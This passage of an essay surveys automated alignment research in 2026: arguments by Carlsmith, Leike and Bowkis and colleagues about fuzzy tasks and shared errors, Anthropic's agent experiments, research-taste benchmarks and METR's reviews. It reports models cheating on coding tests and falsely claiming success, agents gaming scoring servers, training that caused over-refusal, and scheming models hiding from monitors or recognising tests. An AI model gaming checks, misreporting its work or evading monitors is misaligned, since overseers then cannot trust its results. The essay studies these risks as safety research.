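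Companies face the same problem in other fields where they want to use AI, such as biology and business strategy, so they have good commercial reasons to learn how to judge its work. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but companies may get to biology only after they have automated AI research and built much more dangerous systems. Mistakes are also more serious in alignment. Developers can try again after a failed training run, but they may not be able to after trusting a flawed argument that an AI is safe.

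Another commenter added that capabilities research can ultimately be measured objectively, for example by revenue or the production of chips and electricity, whereas people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. Capabilities research might therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people worked on alignment. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and said it made restraint more important.

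### Mistakes that pass review

Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed this worry into a detailed argument in May 2026. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could catastrophically mislead its users even if no AI was scheming. Irving, who proposed debate in 2018, is one of the four.

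Bowkis and colleagues imagine a chain like Clymer's, in which people and each generation of AI agents work on aligning the next one and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is reassuring enough, developers deploy the new agents. If the researchers knew they had found no way to align the next generation, they could stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more that the researchers will believe they have succeeded when they have not.

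They use Leike's distinction between fuzzy tasks and crisp ones, whose results people can check by clear criteria. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because people then give the AI bad feedback and fail to notice its mistakes.

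Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers can't observe what they most want to know. They can't directly test whether a powerful AI would cause serious harm if it could, because the test would have to give it the chance. Instead they test its honesty, examine its internals or experiment on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful one. That judgement is fuzzy, which weakens Carlsmith's case for optimism about experimental research, since people can check an experiment thoroughly and still misjudge what it means for safety. He concedes that the overall argument for an MVP's safety would be partly conceptual, but he hopes people can do most of that part themselves.

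Human scientists misjudge evidence too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed, without evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious consequences, but developers of a dangerous AI may not be able to.

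Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Some will be flaws that happen to please reviewers, and others will be mistakes that no human would make. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI systems may also write more than anyone can review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow.

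Current models already misreport their work, especially on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The tests show that models sometimes fake success instead of reporting failure, but they don't measure how often models would make subtler mistakes in alignment research.

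### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every paper is sound on its own, people can combine the papers badly. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes ten papers that each provide evidence that its successor is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory can make them all wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming, and that a study is always reassuring if the successor isn't scheming and reassuring half the time if it is. After ten independent reassuring studies, the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the studies' shared theory is wrong, in which case they would all be reassuring whether or not the successor is scheming. The probability of scheming after ten reassuring studies is then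 about 9%, and it would still be about 9% after a thousand more of the same kind.

A commenter on the paper's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compared this to the pricing of credit before 2008. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to fail together using data from a period when house prices only rose. Each model looked sound on its own, but together they were catastrophically wrong once prices fell. The commenter doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the assumption behind it.

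Another commenter expected less overconfidence, because people already trust others' work less than their own and would learn to discount AI research in the same way. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity. That would be safer than false confidence, but automated research would lose much of the speed that makes it attractive to Carlsmith. People would also have to discount the research enough, which is difficult when they don't know which mistakes the papers share.

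Bowkis and colleagues discuss two main remedies. One is to train an AI on a related task that is easier to supervise and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill had carried over, people would need a theory that reliably predicts when skills carry over or a way to judge the new tests.

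The other remedy is scalable oversight, such as splitting a hard question into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to a normal one. Splitting helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole. They then have to combine the answers, and no existing method, including debate, does this satisfactorily when the answers are uncertain and depend on one another. Safety engineers sometimes map such dependencies, which could help with the known ones. An agent could also pick out the few most important papers for people to study, but they would then have to trust its choice.

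Proposed experiments could show how serious the problem is. One team could use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also give agents the notes and code from a finished project too recent to be in their training data, and compare how people and agents continue it. They could score both because the project's outcome is already known.

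### What researchers can measure

Leike had given a more hopeful answer in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. He agrees that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, but thinks researchers have made progress measurable in many parts of it. AI agents can test how well a production model behaves, and other agents can test safeguards by attacking them. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a stronger model with labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. They score a method by the fraction it closes of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model, a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). Anthropic later used this measure in its experiments with automated researchers.

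For other areas, Leike suggests writing down criteria for good work, letting AI optimise for them, and revising them until they are hard to cheat. If AI remains bad at choosing promising ideas, it could try many, keep the best results, and replicate the most interesting ones. He adds that choosing ideas takes up only a small share of researchers' time, so automating the engineering would help a lot. It would let people get much more work done, but a choice that takes an hour can decide whether a year of engineering was worth doing.

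Leike doesn't know why his team made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. His best guess is that models don't benefit from reasoning on the fuzzy tasks that the team has correct answers for, so the team's techniques have little to improve. He also expects measurement to become less reliable when people no longer understand what models do, because researchers would then be raising scores on a test they couldn't inspect and didn't fully trust.

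So Leike disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less about what researchers can measure than about how much those measurements help. An AI can raise PGR without anyone judging its taste. But PGR doesn't measure how closely a weak model teaching a strong one resembles a person supervising a superintelligence. People have to judge that, and Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the measures as well. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

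Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's four authors, was the reader who warned Leike that closely related models share their mistakes. In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Pfau also argues that fuzzy judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work. A model that writes code for an experiment has to decide what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, and people can't double-check every decision. He expects these judgements to get worse as models move beyond what people can do. For example, models can learn from mathematicians' many explanations of human proofs, but there are no such examples for proofs beyond human ability, so developers would have to rely more on what raters happen to prefer.

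This limits what Leike can gain from replication. Repeating an experiment reduces errors due to chance, but if the same model makes the same questionable choice each time, the result will look more reliable without being more correct. Using models from different companies would help more, to the extent that they make different mistakes. Researchers could estimate how much the mistakes differ by testing the models on problems with known answers, though they would still have to judge whether the mistakes would be as independent in alignment research.

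## Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents did alignment research, from coming up with ideas to testing them. Leike co-wrote the first. Both studies use problems whose answers a computer can score, so they test his proposal on crisp tasks, not the fuzzy ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

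In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The method goes back to the Superalignment team's experiments, which Burns and colleagues described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The weak teacher often labels examples wrongly, and the strong student may learn to copy these mistakes. Ideally, the student instead learns the intended task and does it better than the teacher.

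The performance gap recovered compares the student with its teacher and with a copy of the student trained on correct labels:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct labels. If the student gets 75% right after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student is only as good as its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones. A negative PGR means that the student is worse than its teacher.

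Researchers can calculate PGR only because they have the correct labels and hide them during the experiment. People supervising a superintelligence on questions too hard for them to answer would have no correct labels, so they would have to assume that a method with a high PGR in experiments still worked.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers is better. The student and teacher both came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the student was about eight times the teacher's size. The agents came up with methods, ran the training and sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. They shared findings and code with one another.

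Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. This supports Leike's premise that a lab can turn money into alignment research, at least on problems like this one.

People still had to organise the search. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internals or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, Anthropic reports, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Copies of one model tend to share ideas as well as mistakes. Prescribing a step-by-step workflow also made the results worse, because it stopped the agents from trying an idea with a small test before committing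 to it.

One of the agents' methods estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is, partly from whether the untrained student agrees with it. It then corrects the doubtful labels and trains the student on the result. This method reached a PGR of 0.78.

Wen and colleagues tested how well such ideas carry over to other problems. The best method reached 0.94 when the student checked mathematical answers and 0.47 when it checked code, about double the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's abilities without training, which were much weaker on code.

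Anthropic also tried the label-correcting method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) made this failure its main criticism of the study. Anthropic's summary describes the trial as a test of the most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues, the method tested was the one that had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence of how the top-scoring method would do. They suspect theトrial failed because they asked the model for its own preferences in too simple a way. One failed trial doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

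The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the human researchers had foreseen, and found new ways after the researchers tried to prevent it. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Yudkowsky had warned that training pushes an AI to exploit flaws in whatever check its trainers use, and these agents exploited such flaws while searching for a high score. The 0.97 score may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and use the test results to choose between methods.

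The experiments gave more support to Leike's premise that judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and check the agents' methods than to devise them themselves. But they expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, since the agents may then find methods that work for reasons people can't understand.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a good solution could help with fuzzy tasks. With a method that worked across many subjects, developers could train an AI on imperfect human judgements, for example about how to plan a research project, and get an AI with better judgement than its teachers. This would answer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Open Philanthropy's prejudiced judges. The mixed results on code show that the agents have not found such a method, and a fuzzy task has no answer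 key for checking whether one worked.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten faults that real models have, including deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got only about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, so the agents could try 1,601 methods in all.

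Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark, for example, would close half the gap. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A monitoring model read each method's code beforehand and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

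The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke misconduct in another. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

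These results depend on people having chosen good measures. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points but made the model refuse too many harmless requests, while the best attempt without that fault got 22. Chen and colleagues had expected agents to find this shortcut and had added a check for it, but they would have had to anticipate any other shortcut to check for it too.

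Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, has raised a related doubt about AI companies in general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she finds it hard to tell whether their training has only taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. The unseen benchmarks and Petri make this less likely for the August methods, but a model might still behave well because it recognises all of these evaluations as tests.

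### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

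The humans got one attempt, with no chance to test and revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap because an idea that worked on two benchmarks but failed on a third scored zero. Agents could see which benchmark an idea had failed and try again. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while passing the check for lost capabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison between humans and agents. They see them as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

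The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scores, which favours lucky measurements. To take an invented error as an example, if 150 equally good methods were each measured with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. An error of that size could explain most of the agents' lead on sycophancy, where they closed 26% of the gap and the best human idea closed 12%, but not their lead on jailbreaks.

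The check for lost capabilities covered general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but it was weak and could miss a drop of about 11 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was too small to count as real under the check, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten cases. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore have come with a loss of usefulness.

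After the runs, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors look for cheating, and these flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these reran the same training in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. This is reassuring about these agents but weaker evidence about a scheming one, since Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The same model that had done the research also reviewed the flagged cases.

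In a separate comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents had a survey of the human literature in both sets of runs, and they relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. People had also decided beforehand which faults mattered and how to measure them, and Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in those decisions.

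### A weaker model trains a stronger one

A small trial at the end of the August study comes closest to Leike's and Clymer's plans. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to its 156 on an index that combines many capability tests. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

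Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

So a model can improve the measured behaviour of a somewhat stronger one without copying from a model stronger still. Clymer's chain requires this to be possible at every step. But the capability difference was small. Petri was an independent test in the experiments on small models, whereas here Sonnet 5 kept whichever data raised the Petri score most, so part of the gain may be specific to the audit. The comparison with the released model also favours the automated method, since Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems outside the ten. Chen and colleagues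 did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

They did reject training data that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. But this checks for only one symptom, which a scheming model could also hide.

The trial also does not answer Yudkowsky's main question, because nobody had to establish that Sonnet 5 was trustworthy before using it. A scheming model could write data that raised the audit score and also passed on its own aims. People could have read all 2,400 examples, but a harmful pattern might not be visible in any single one.

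Chen and colleagues name two further obstacles to repeating the trial with stronger models. The first is that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training an AI on the history of earlier models to predict which faults will appear next. That could work for faults that develop gradually, but it would not help with the kind Yudkowsky predicts. That kind first appears when an AI expects to win against its makers, so the history would contain no examples of it.

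The other obstacle is how long experiments take. Agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour. Some serious faults may only show up when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. In Carlsmith's terms, the safety loop would then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, even if agents were equally good at both kinds of research.

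### Research judgement with and without a score

Anthropic suggests that agents may make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas when each takes few resources to test. When experiments take more resources, agents also have to choose well which ones to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill on eight AI research problems, including making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions.

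A model's efficiency is measured by how much computing time it needs to match the best expert's score, compared with the time the expert used. If the expert reached a score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the model would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

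Every problem came with a clear score, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two earlier models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a habit that would lead an alignment researcher to report safety gains that don't exist.

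None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. But it does mean these problems, like those in Anthropic's two studies, could be solved by combining and adapting known methods. Yudkowsky and Soares think that aligning superintelligence requires insights beyond the reach of humanity's best scientists, and none of these experiments required such insights.

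TasteVal also gives models the problem to solve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing between possible projects, which is closer to what Yudkowsky says the field cannot do. Experienced safety researchers rated research proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Models then had to say which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would be right 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing.

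Claude Opus 5 took both tests. With a clear score to aim for, it was about as efficient as the best expert on the four TasteVal problems used for the hidden-score test. On TASTE, it did little better than chance. The tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the contrast fits Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, and the worry of Carlsmith's commenter that capabilities research is easier to automate because its results are easier to measure.

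The human ratings also give Yudkowsky some support. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping the 92 pairs on which researchers were confident and the ratings were far apart. Even this agreement doesn't show that the researchers were right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have helped. But if the field couldn't recognise any progress, discussion should have brought confident researchers closer together less often, unless they were converging on a shared mistake.

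Developers could try to train models to do better on such ratings. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors said it was unclear whether gains on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others, and thought models would already be much stronger if this were easy.

### Trusting the researchers

In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they considered the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They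 called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on an internal version of the report.

This fits both Carlsmith's sweet spot and the first half of Yudkowsky's dilemma, since the models are safe largely because they are weak. The plan needs AI researchers that remain trustworthy once they are no longer weak, and Anthropic's two studies did not measure whether their agents would remain so. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.
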